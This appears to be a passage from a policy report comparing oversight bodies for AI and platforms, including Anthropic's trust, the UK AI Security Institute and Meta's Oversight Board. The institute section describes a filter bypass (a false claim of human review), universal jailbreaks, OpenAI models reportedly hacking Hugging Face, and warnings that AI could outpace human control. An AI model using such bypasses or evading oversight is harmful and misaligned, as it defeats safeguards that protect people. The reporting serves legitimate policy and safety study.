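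An employee vote could protect the trust if the founders lost interest in the mission, because many people join Anthropic for its stated commitment to safety. But it would probably offer little protection in a dispute between the trustees and a popular chief executive. When OpenAI's board and chief executive were in conflict in 2023, nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive.

The full terms of Anthropic's trust are hard to check. The agreement that governs it was still unpublished in early October, as was a separate voting agreement that loops thought might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. OpenAI's main terms are easier to check because they are in public agreements with two attorneys general, who must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes. An attorney general can object on the public's behalf, though a future one may take less interest.

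The trust also leaves in place the pressures that defeated OpenAI's board. The new share structure protects Anthropic from investors' votes, but OpenAI's investors had no votes on its board in 2023 either. They had money and computing power, and the staff could leave. Anthropic's researchers can leave too, and the company buys much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which also own non-voting shares in it. If directors elected by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders would still control 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and employees might well follow him to a competitor. The trustees would have stronger legal rights than the public shareholders, but they would still need a successor whom the staff would accept.

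### Evidence that either body can say no

OpenAI's old board is the only one of these bodies publicly known to have acted against management's wishes, and its decision was reversed in less than a week. There is no publicly known case of the Safety and Security Committee halting or delaying a model under its 2025 powers, or of Anthropic's trust publicly opposing management, for example by removing a director or objecting to a release. Both bodies have people, access to information and formal authority, but neither has visibly passed the sixth test.

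This is weak evidence that they have no influence. Kolter could have persuaded OpenAI to change a model before anyone planned a release date, and Anthropic's trustees privately advise its leaders on major decisions. But nobody outside the companies can confirm such successes. As Aprill said of OpenAI, "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

A conflict at OpenAI might be easier to recognise, because the committee could halt a release itself. At Anthropic, a director elected by the trust could vote against a release without outsiders knowing whether the trustees had asked for that vote. But Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, so American securities rules now require it to report a director's resignation or removal within four business days.

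## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has no formal power over companies, unlike OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust, but it has done far more visible work. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, and developers have fixed flaws its staff found. In the autumn of 2026, it lost early access to new American models for more than two weeks after the White House asked companies to withhold them.

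### From taskforce to institute

The idea for the institute came from a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that "the pace of development was surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the time, the government was setting up a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and spent the summer recruiting researchers.

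At the Bletchley Park summit that November, Sunak announced the institute as a permanent body for a team that already had staff and funding. Australia's government, by contrast, announced its advisory body first and then looked for members.

The institute could also hire more freely than most of the civil service. It advertised technical research jobs outside the usual pay framework, with an allowance on top of salary. Companies still pay more, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that the institute has been effective at bringing technical talent into government. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had over a hundred technical experts. The institute calls itself the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security.

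The institute's leaders kept their direct access to the prime minister after Sunak left office. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The current director, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI. Leung could take a technical team's findings to the prime minister herself, instead of sending them through the usual layers of officials, any of whom could delay them or tone them down.

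Three prime ministers from two parties have supported the institute, whereas ministers lost interest in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as governments changed. The most likely reason is that the institute studies dangers that worried ministers more each year, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It could also tell them about unreleased models.

The institute's annual budget has also grown, to roughly $80 million, about eight times its American counterpart's. The 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The announcement did not break down the sum, so the institute's share is unclear.

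### What the testers found

Developers give the institute models before release under voluntary agreements. Its staff measure what a model could do if misused, such as break into a computer network unaided, and how well the developer's safeguards work. They test the safeguards by looking for ways to get the model to answer requests it should refuse, such as questions about making a biological weapon. A method that works across many such requests is called a universal jailbreak.

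The first public summary of this work, published in December 2025, covered more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. However, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

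Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on the science department's annual report, write that tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Anthropic described some of them in September 2025. British and American government testers found they could get past its filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the conversation, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also disguised harmful exchanges in a way the filters did not recognise, which led the company to redesign part of its safeguards.

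These fixes changed products, and few of the bodies in the earlier sections can point to as many. They are weaker evidence on the sixth test, because a company that hands over a model for testing generally wants to know how people might break it. No outsider has reported that a developer cancelled or delayed a release because the institute objected.

The institute has also been selective about what it publishes. The trends report aggregated its results, so readers could learn that safeguards were improving in general but not which company had the worst ones. The institute has been more open about some individual models. In April 2026 it published an evaluation showing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments asked to learn from its work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

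### From safety to security

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not work on freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images.

Kyle told Parliament in a letter about the change, *Letter AI Security Institute*, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, although the new name suggested a narrower concern with hostile people. The institute continued to study whether humans could keep control of advanced systems, and that subject dominated its advice to the prime minister in late 2026.

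The institute therefore seems to have lost little in its main field when it was renamed. The loss was in peripheral subjects, such as biased decisions about welfare or jobs, which the data ethics centre's board had covered until it closed.

### Seventeen days without new models

In early September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in the House of Commons. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

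On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter reason: "because they're American companies".

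The security argument has some merit. A model that finds unknown software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and every extra tester is another place it could leak from. But the American government already knew the British institute, which had published a joint study with its American counterpart only two months before. The request also fitted a wider pattern. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new OpenAI and Anthropic models.

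The White House then changed its mind. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute's scientists were testing the latest generation of models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It may have lasted longer for Anthropic, because Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September episode as the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. It is unclear whether the White House was also behind the first refusal.

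The institute could have kept working even if it had lost access permanently. Its staff can download open-weight models without permission, and the institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Staff could also test closed models after release, as any customer can, but they would then find flaws at the same time as attackers and with less help from the developer's engineers.

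A British law that made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would probably have helped prevent the interruption. The White House had only made a request, and a legal duty to the British government would have given the company a good reason to refuse. But the US government could still forbid an American company to hand over a model, and the company might decide not to sell in Britain.

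### The law that has not arrived

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers.

Two years later neither has happened. The institute still describes itself as a directorate of the science department, and it has no statutory footing or legal power to demand a model. Like the data ethics centre before it, it is waiting for a promised statute, though it has far more money and attention.

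Pressure for a law increased after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In a September letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering statutory requirements.

The government announced several measures on 12 October (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The government would make more use of advanced AI to defend its own systems, after two pilots helped find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Ministers would also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to deal with AI systems that escape human control and to get near misses reported.

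Most of these measures would protect the possible victims of an AI incident. The bill mainly puts duties on essential services such as hospitals and water companies, along with data centres and IT suppliers, which would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but the measures did not require the agent's developer to let the institute examine it. Narayan appealed to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

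Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He said early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He used this example to argue, correctly, that laws need expert institutions behind them. The inspectors, however, had a legal right to enter mills without the owners' consent. The institute has many more experts but no such right, so it depends on companies agreeing to give it access.

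### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November de Zoete and the institute's research director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter on the growing risks. The government published it the next day as AI Security Institute (2026), at Burnham's request.

They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, clear proof of a sharp acceleration might come only once it had begun.

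Some of their evidence came from the institute's own tests. The length of the hacking tasks that AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and that the strongest models since then were improving even faster.

Burnham read the main conclusion aloud to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One of the proposed agreement's four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks.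 For now, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

Few advisers get a response like that within a day, though the letter was only part of the cause. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with AI tools, had just forced services offline, and Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. Still, the institute clearly has de facto authority inside the British government, which is different from authority over AI companies. Its authority in government also depends on the prime minister, who chose to make the letter public.

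The institute has given Parliament less attention. In another September letter published by UK Parliament, a committee studying AI and the workforce complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for a reply. The date it was then offered fell in a recess, when its members would be away.

### Whether testers should depend on consent

Supporters of voluntary access argue that companies are more candid with a tester who cannot punish them. A developer can hand over an unfinished model, explain where its engineers think the safeguards are weak, and get free help fixing them. If the same information could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to check every answer first. A statute would also have to define what companies must provide, and the definition could be out of date within a year.

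The institute's record supports this argument. It tested over 30 models in its first two years, while the EU's AI Office, which can legally demand access to models, had not announced a formal evaluation in its first four months with that power. The comparison is unfair to the AI Office, which is newer to testing and has less money, but it suggests that a legal right to access a model is not much use without people who know how to test it.

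The opposing argument is that testers who need a company's permission have reason to avoid offending it. The company decides which model to submit and how long the testers have. If they publish something embarrassing, they may get less time with the next model, or none. There is no evidence that the institute has softened a finding for this reason, and its letter to Burnham offered little reassurance about the industry. But outsiders would struggle to detect such softening, especially in aggregated results.

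Voluntary access also works worst with the companies that most need testing. A developer that has cut corners to release a model quickly has more to lose from testing than a careful one, so it has a stronger incentive to say it is too busy.

Whether companies keep cooperating depends largely on why they do it now. If they mainly want the free expertise, they will probably continue whatever Parliament does. If they cooperate partly because refusal might bring stricter rules, as Araujo and colleagues suspected in 2024, then each year without a bill makes refusal a little safer. The events of September 2026 fit the second explanation better, since OpenAI and Anthropic faced a request from the US government, which could hurt them, and had no obligation to the UK government, which could not. But the companies may also have valued the testing and not thought it worth a quarrel with the White House.

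A reserve power to compel access might keep most of the benefits of both approaches. The institute would keep working by agreement and could use the power only if a company refused. Companies might still become more guarded once the power existed, so the outcome would depend largely on how rarely the institute used it and whether a separate regulator handled the penalties.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would reduce the dependence in another way, by giving the institute more to do besides testing models before release. They suggest that Inspect, its free evaluation software, which several other national institutes already use, could become the industry's standard tool. They also suggest that the institute could help set requirements for private testing firms and develop ways to verify companies' claims about their models. This work would continue if Washington intervened again. But the institute's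 advice on testing AI is valuable largely because its staff have examined the newest models, so if companies stopped sharing them, it would lose some of its authority in these roles too.

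## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, promised in advance to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on whether particular posts should stay up or come down, and the board has issued such rulings since January 2021. This gives the board more power than Britain's AI Security Institute, which tells companies what it finds and lets them decide what to do about it.

The board judges posts rather than AI models, but automated systems make many of the decisions it reviews. For example, when a human reviewer finds that an image breaks Meta's rules, Meta can add the image to a bank that software uses to remove every later copy. In 2022 the board reviewed a case in which Meta had mistakenly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Such an error can affect thousands or even millions of posts, according to the board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential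 Institution*. Meta has since set up a team to manage the banks and a way to spot wrongly banked images sooner.

### The charter, the trust and the members

Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) announced the board in 2018 after scandals over personal data and hate speech. It published a charter in September 2019 and set up a trust to fund the board a month later. It named the first 20 members in May 2020, and they chose their first cases that October. The board therefore had rules and a funding structure before anyone could object to its members, whereas Google named its council's members first and never published a charter.

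When Facebook launched the board's charter, it committed to carrying out rulings even when its leadership disagreed, according to Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019). The 2023 version of the charter makes one exception, for rulings that would break the law (Oversight Board, 2023).

Meta's payments to the trust are irrevocable, so Meta cannot take money back after a ruling it dislikes. The trust works through a separate company, which hires the staff and signs contracts with the board's members. However, Meta chooses the trustees, and the trustees formally appoint the members.

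Facebook picked the first four co-chairs and then chose the other members with them (Facebook, *Welcoming the Oversight Board*, 2020). The board now finds its own candidates and votes on them, and the trustees accept or reject each one within 30 days. Members serve three-year terms, for nine years at most. Under the June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), the trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision about content.

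Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, most of the trustees and most of the board. Meta can rewrite the bylaws covering its own duties if the trustees consent, but it can remove the board's existing powers only if two-thirds of the board's members agree. Neither Google's council nor Axon's board is known to have had comparable protection.

### How a case reaches the board

A user who wrote or reported a post and lost an appeal within Meta has 15 days to take the case to the board. Meta can also refer cases but rarely does. Of the 558,235 appeals in 2024, only eight came from Meta, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The board chooses which cases to hear and prefers those that could guide later decisions.

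Five members decide a standard case, including at least one from the region the post mainly affects. The whole board sees their draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing a case, or 30 days if it is urgent.

Meta has seven days to carry out the board's decision to restore or remove a post. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but only has to act on them if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. The board can add recommendations about Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these publicly within 60 days but is free to reject them. Meta can also ask the board for a policy advisory opinion on a general question, which isn't binding either.

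### Binding rulings and advice in practice

A case from Iran shows that a ruling and the advice that comes with it can differ greatly in scope. During the 2022 protests, people used the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei", about the country's supreme leader. Meta treated the slogan as a threat, but the board argued that in this context it was political rhetoric.

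The board's rulings were binding only on the case before it. But Meta accepted the argument and reversed its position on the slogan for as long as the protests continued. By the board's count, Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29 per cent across the same pages, groups and accounts.

A 2024 opinion on the Arabic word "shaheed" probably affected more people, although it was not binding. The word loosely means "martyr", and Meta had been removing posts that applied it to people on its list of dangerous individuals. It accounted for more removals than any other single word. The board objected that the word is not always praise, and Meta adopted most of its recommendations. The board's data team later found that the daily number of posts containing the word and viewed more than 50,000 times had risen by 19.5 per cent.

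Advice that Meta accepts can therefore have more effect than a binding order. But such advice is weaker evidence of the board's power, because Meta could have refused it. Meta requests these opinions itself, so it was presumably already open to changing the "shaheed" rule.

### The record in numbers

The board issued 65 decisions in 2024, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-one were summary decisions, which cover cases in which Meta has already admitted a mistake and reversed itself. These may help explain why an error happened, but they don't show that the board forced Meta to do anything. Only the other 34 could count towards the sixth test, which is whether oversight changes what an unwilling party does.

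The annual report does not give the share of Meta's decisions that the board overturned. That share would be hard to interpret because the board selects its cases and Meta had conceded nearly half of them.

Appeals Centre Europe takes many more cases than the board, so its results give some idea of how often platforms get things wrong. The board's trust created the centre, which settles disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to *Meta H2 2024 Bi-Annual Report*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. The centre covers several platforms, and people mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, so this figure is not Meta's general error rate.

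The Oversight Board says in its five-year report that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of the board's recommendations, which is the best-known figure for its influence. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* repeats it. But the annual report's similar figure of 74 per cent includes recommendations still in progress and those Meta describes as work it already does.

The board also checks whether Meta has published evidence of each change. By August 2025 it had found published evidence that Meta had fully implemented 60 recommendations and partly implemented 47, about a third of the total. Meta reported progress on another 89 and said it had dealt with a further 47, but published nothing to prove it. Meta had declined, omitted or reframed the remaining 72.

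Meta's own count also shows much unfinished work. The company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to the *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In the report's appendix, Meta tracked 89 of them and marked only 21 as complete.

### Deepfakes and AI labels

In September 2026 the board ruled on a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI, of a local politician in Britain that Meta had left on Facebook. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) overturned Meta's decision and required it to remove the video because it contained hate speech against refugees. The ruling was based on the video's message, so a genuine recording of the same words might have broken the same rule.

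A second case that month concerned an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman by manipulating her likeness. The board ordered its removal too, but the video was part of a viral series of similar posts across social media, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Ordering the removal of one video is a weak remedy for a viral series, because Meta decides whether it can find and remove identical copies, and anyone can generate a slightly different video in minutes. The board also criticised Meta's wider protections against deepfakes, which MediaPost's *Oversight Board* (2026) summarised as "inadequate".

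The board's advice on AI media has affected far more content than its orders have. After a case about an altered video of Joe Biden, it recommended that Meta label content made or changed with AI, and Meta began doing so in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked for more information on about 2 per cent of the Facebook items and 4 per cent of the Instagram ones. Some people presumably noticed a label without clicking, so these figures don't show how many people the labels helped.

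### What Meta still controls

Meta decides what the board may review. The board's scope excludes WhatsApp, Messenger, private Instagram messages and posts on Facebook's marketplace. The scope has grown slowly. Users had complained to the board about disabled accounts since 2020, but it did not publish its first decision on one until June 2026. According to SMEX, a digital rights group, the board upheld the permanent ban but criticised Meta's transparency and appeals process.

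Meta also controls much of the evidence the board sees. It must give the board the post, its history and the reason for Meta's decision. It can refuse requests for more information on technical, legal, privacy or safety grounds, or if it judges that the board doesn't reasonably need it. The board says in its five-year report that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

Meta can even withdraw a request for the board's advice, as it did with one about war content after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* accepted that Russian threats to platform employees left Meta in a no-win situation, but pointed out that the danger had existed before Meta asked for advice. The withdrawal also confirmed critics' expectation that Meta would keep the decision for itself when the stakes were high enough.

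The clearest example came in January 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a large change in policy. Meta lifted its ban on calling gay people mentally ill and stopped proactively scanning for less severe violations, InnovationAus reported. It also replaced its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. Meta did not get the board's approval first, and the charter did not require it to. By April the board had responded with 17 recommendations.

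Meta later asked the board which factors to weigh when introducing Community Notes in other countries, but by then it had already chosen the system. The board's response in March 2026 was critical. According to a summary in finanzen.at's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026), the notes were not an effective substitute for fact-checking.

The board can do little when Meta does not act on its advice. In October 2026 its co-chairs complained that Meta had wrongly taken action against an Instagram account of the American "No Kings" protest movement and against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. After Brazil's 2022 election the board had asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election enforcement worked. Meta still had not done so, according to Oversight Board (2026), and the co-chairs repeated the request.

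### Shrinking funds and hopes for a role in AI

The irrevocable trust protects money that Meta has already paid, but doesn't guarantee future payments. The bylaws commit Meta to at least six years of funding in advance. After that, Meta reviews the trust's annual reports, judges how effective the board has been, and decides how much more to give.

Meta gave the board $130 million at its launch and $150 million in 2022, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026). Accounts of the next round differ. The board's annual report describes a $30 million contribution in 2024, while *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report of at least $30 million a year for three years.

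In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff expected more layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. In May the board announced new funding, which MediaPost put at $13 million, to keep it running through 2028. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, called this a renewed commitment, but the new funding does not settle what happens after 2028.

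Platformer pointed to the cost of AI infrastructure and to Meta's move from human to automated moderation as reasons for the cut, and nothing in these reports suggests that Meta was punishing the board for a ruling. A board that loses staff will hear fewer cases whatever the reason. The board's 2026 case numbers had reached at least 47 in one version of the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Because a single decision can cover several cases, the board may finish the year well below its 2024 total of 65 decisions.

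Meta is giving AI more of the work the board was set up to check. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) say that it has begun using more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. Carozza, a co-chair of the board, argues that the board keeps human judgement involved in these decisions. Carozza also wants to share the board's lessons with AI developers. One option in the funding talks was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other technology platforms. By late 2025, however, no other social media company had followed Meta's example.

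The board's design may also be hard to transfer to AI developers. A post doesn't change, so a panel can study it for 90 days and then restore or remove it. But a chatbot keeps writing new answers, and a ruling on one of them would achieve little unless the developer changed the model. An equivalent board would need a say in training, safeguards or releases, and Meta's board can only advise on general questions of that kind.

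### A real check or borrowed legitimacy

The board's defenders can point out that it regularly tells Meta to reverse decisions, and that Meta does so. By the board's account, Meta has kept its promises to honour the rulings and to answer recommendations publicly. Meta's board can put a post back online and publicly explain why, whereas Axon's board could only resign when the company stopped listening. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek credits the Oversight Board with meaningful independence, real reforms and new information about how Meta moderates content.

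Yet the title of Douek's 2024 paper, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, is critical of the board. Douek wrote in an earlier paper, *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, that the board has power over Meta "only insofar and for as long as Meta permits it to". Ben Wyskida, a spokesman for a group of critics called the Real Facebook Oversight Board, went further after the January 2025 changes, saying that the members had been "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized" and should all resign (The Citizens, *Fast Company*, 2025).

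A mass resignation would have denied Meta the benefit of the members' reputations, but it would also have ended the board's binding rulings. The members have stayed and criticised Meta openly, which makes it harder to dismiss them as decoration. The critics are more convincing when they argue that Meta chose to give away little power. The board has nothing like the legal control over Meta that OpenAI's foundation has, on paper, over OpenAI, and restoring one protest post barely affects Meta. The January 2025 changes affected what Meta's systems look for across billions of posts, and Meta has never promised to obey outsiders on a decision of that size.

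## What studies of public agencies show about survival and independence

Nine selected cases cannot show how likely a new oversight body is to survive or have influence. Political scientists have studied much larger samples of permanent government agencies, mainly in the United States and Western Europe. Their research isn't about AI, but it gives a rough idea of how often governments close the agencies they create and how much difference legal independence makes.

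### How often agencies close

Scholars long assumed that government agencies almost never disappear. The best-known evidence came from Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15 per cent, had disappeared.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He used the federal government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, which is also the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

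The difference arises mainly from how the two men chose their agencies. An agency that opened in 1935 and closed in 1943, for example, appears in neither of Kaufman's lists, so he missed many short-lived agencies. He also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer than those outside. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) quotes his admission that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

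Lewis's 251 closures occurred over nearly 6,500 agency-years (one agency existing for one year), or almost 4 per cent a year. Kaufman's 27 closures over half a century work out at roughly 0.3 per cent a year. Both figures could be right, because Kaufman mostly measured the risk to established agencies and Lewis the risk to newer ones. Lewis's figure is more relevant to AI oversight bodies because nearly all of them are new.

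An agency's work can continue after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the transport department. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Under this rule the US AI Safety Institute would probably count as a survivor, because the government renamed it but kept it in the same agency.

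Other research is consistent with Lewis's high figure. Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organisations die and found the highest average rates in the American federal government, though Glor had expected them in the private sector.

### What raises or lowers the risk

Lewis wanted to know which agencies were most at risk as well as how many closed. He estimated each agency's hazard rate, which is its chance of closing in a given year if it has survived until then. In his model, the hazard rate at age t is:

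h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age, each x is a characteristic of the agency or its political situation, and each β measures how much that characteristic affects the risk. For agencies that Congress created by law, β was −0.73. Since exp(−0.73) is about 0.48, these agencies had roughly half the risk of otherwise similar ones created by executive action.

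An agency's risk of being terminated rose by about two-thirds when the president was from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The risk also roughly doubled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, probably because an unpopular agency then had fewer defenders in power. The risk was highest when one party lost control of the whole government to the other. A separate line in the federal budget made no clear difference, but Lewis used this as a rough measure of size, and a budget line can contain very little money.

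A statute may do less to prolong an agency's life than it appears to, because Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency with broad support, and that agency might have lasted longer anyway. Boin and colleagues studied 63 organisations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term as president (1933–1936), of which 16 still existed in 2007. Those that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average, against 23 for the others. But once the researchers allowed for other characteristics, the effect of a statute was no longer statistically significant. With a sample this small, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

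Their results also suggest that independence may not protect a new body in its early years. Organisations with a board or commission at the top were at greater risk than others for about their first six and a half years, and at lower risk after that. Organisations outside the existing bureaucracy showed a similar pattern. One possible reason is that a young independent body has no department to defend it and has not yet built support of its own.

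In Roosevelt's case, Democrats created all the organisations and controlled both the presidency and Congress when 83 per cent of the closures happened, so the main threat came from the founders' own party rather than from hostile successors. Some of the organisations had been set up to relieve poverty during the Depression and may have closed because their work had ended.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that an agency's risk of being closed started low, peaked at about five years and then mostly declined. The paper reanalysed Lewis's data without the temporary agencies, which left 398 agencies, 227 of which had closed. The results fitted neither of two theories well. The older one held that agencies are most vulnerable when they are new and become safer as they gain allies. The other implied that they are safest when new, while the coalition that created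 them is still in power.

Carpenter and Lewis explain this pattern with a model in which politicians learn about an agency mainly from its rare failures. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so a politician waits for more evidence. She closes the agency only when its failures and departures from her wishes have cost her more than:

cost of closing the agency + value of waiting to learn more

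Politicians therefore rarely close an agency in its first months, and an agency that has survived for decades has probably proved reliable enough to keep. The model also fits the more surprising finding that agencies were safer when the government had a large deficit. Closing an agency usually costs money at first, even if the politicians closing it say they want to save money.

### Independence in law and in practice

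An agency can survive for decades without being free to act on its own judgement. In *De facto independence after delegation*, Maggetti (2007) compared 16 Western European regulators in fields such as finance, telecommunications and competition. He used legal rules to assess their formal independence, including how long members serve, who can dismiss them and where the budget comes from. He assessed independence in practice using evidence such as how often people moved between the regulator and politics or industry, and how much politicians influenced its budget and decisions.

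The legal rules were a poor guide to practice. In Gilardi and Maggetti's chart of the 16 regulators, formal independence accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in practical independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and the Dutch telecommunications regulator was less so. The sample is too small to prove that the rules have no effect, but anyone reading only the statutes would have misjudged many of these regulators.

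Older regulators and those belonging to a European network of regulators tended to be more independent of politicians. So did regulators with strong legal protection in countries where several political actors could block a change in the law, which suggests that a statute protects a regulator best when it is difficult to amend.

Strong legal protection can also encourage governments to appoint political allies to regulators. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2015) analysed about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. People with ties to a governing party were much more likely to get the job when the regulator had greater formal independence. Ministers who cannot give a regulator orders apparently try to choose someone who will act as they want without being told.

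Ennser-Jedenastik also cites work by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, who found that the heads of legally independent agencies were less likely to lose their jobs when the government changed. Together, the two findings suggest that legal protection makes agency heads harder to remove, and so makes the initial choice of who to appoint more important. An appointee with party ties can still be competent and independent-minded.

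Even a regulator with its full legal powers may not achieve what its founders hoped. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) found that the formal independence of national competition authorities had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation, though its author accepted that independence in practice might matter. Politicians can also take powers back. Rangoni's *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (2022) describes governments publicly questioning the powers they had given to regulators, especially in sensitive fields such as energy.

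### Three explanations for bodies that do not work

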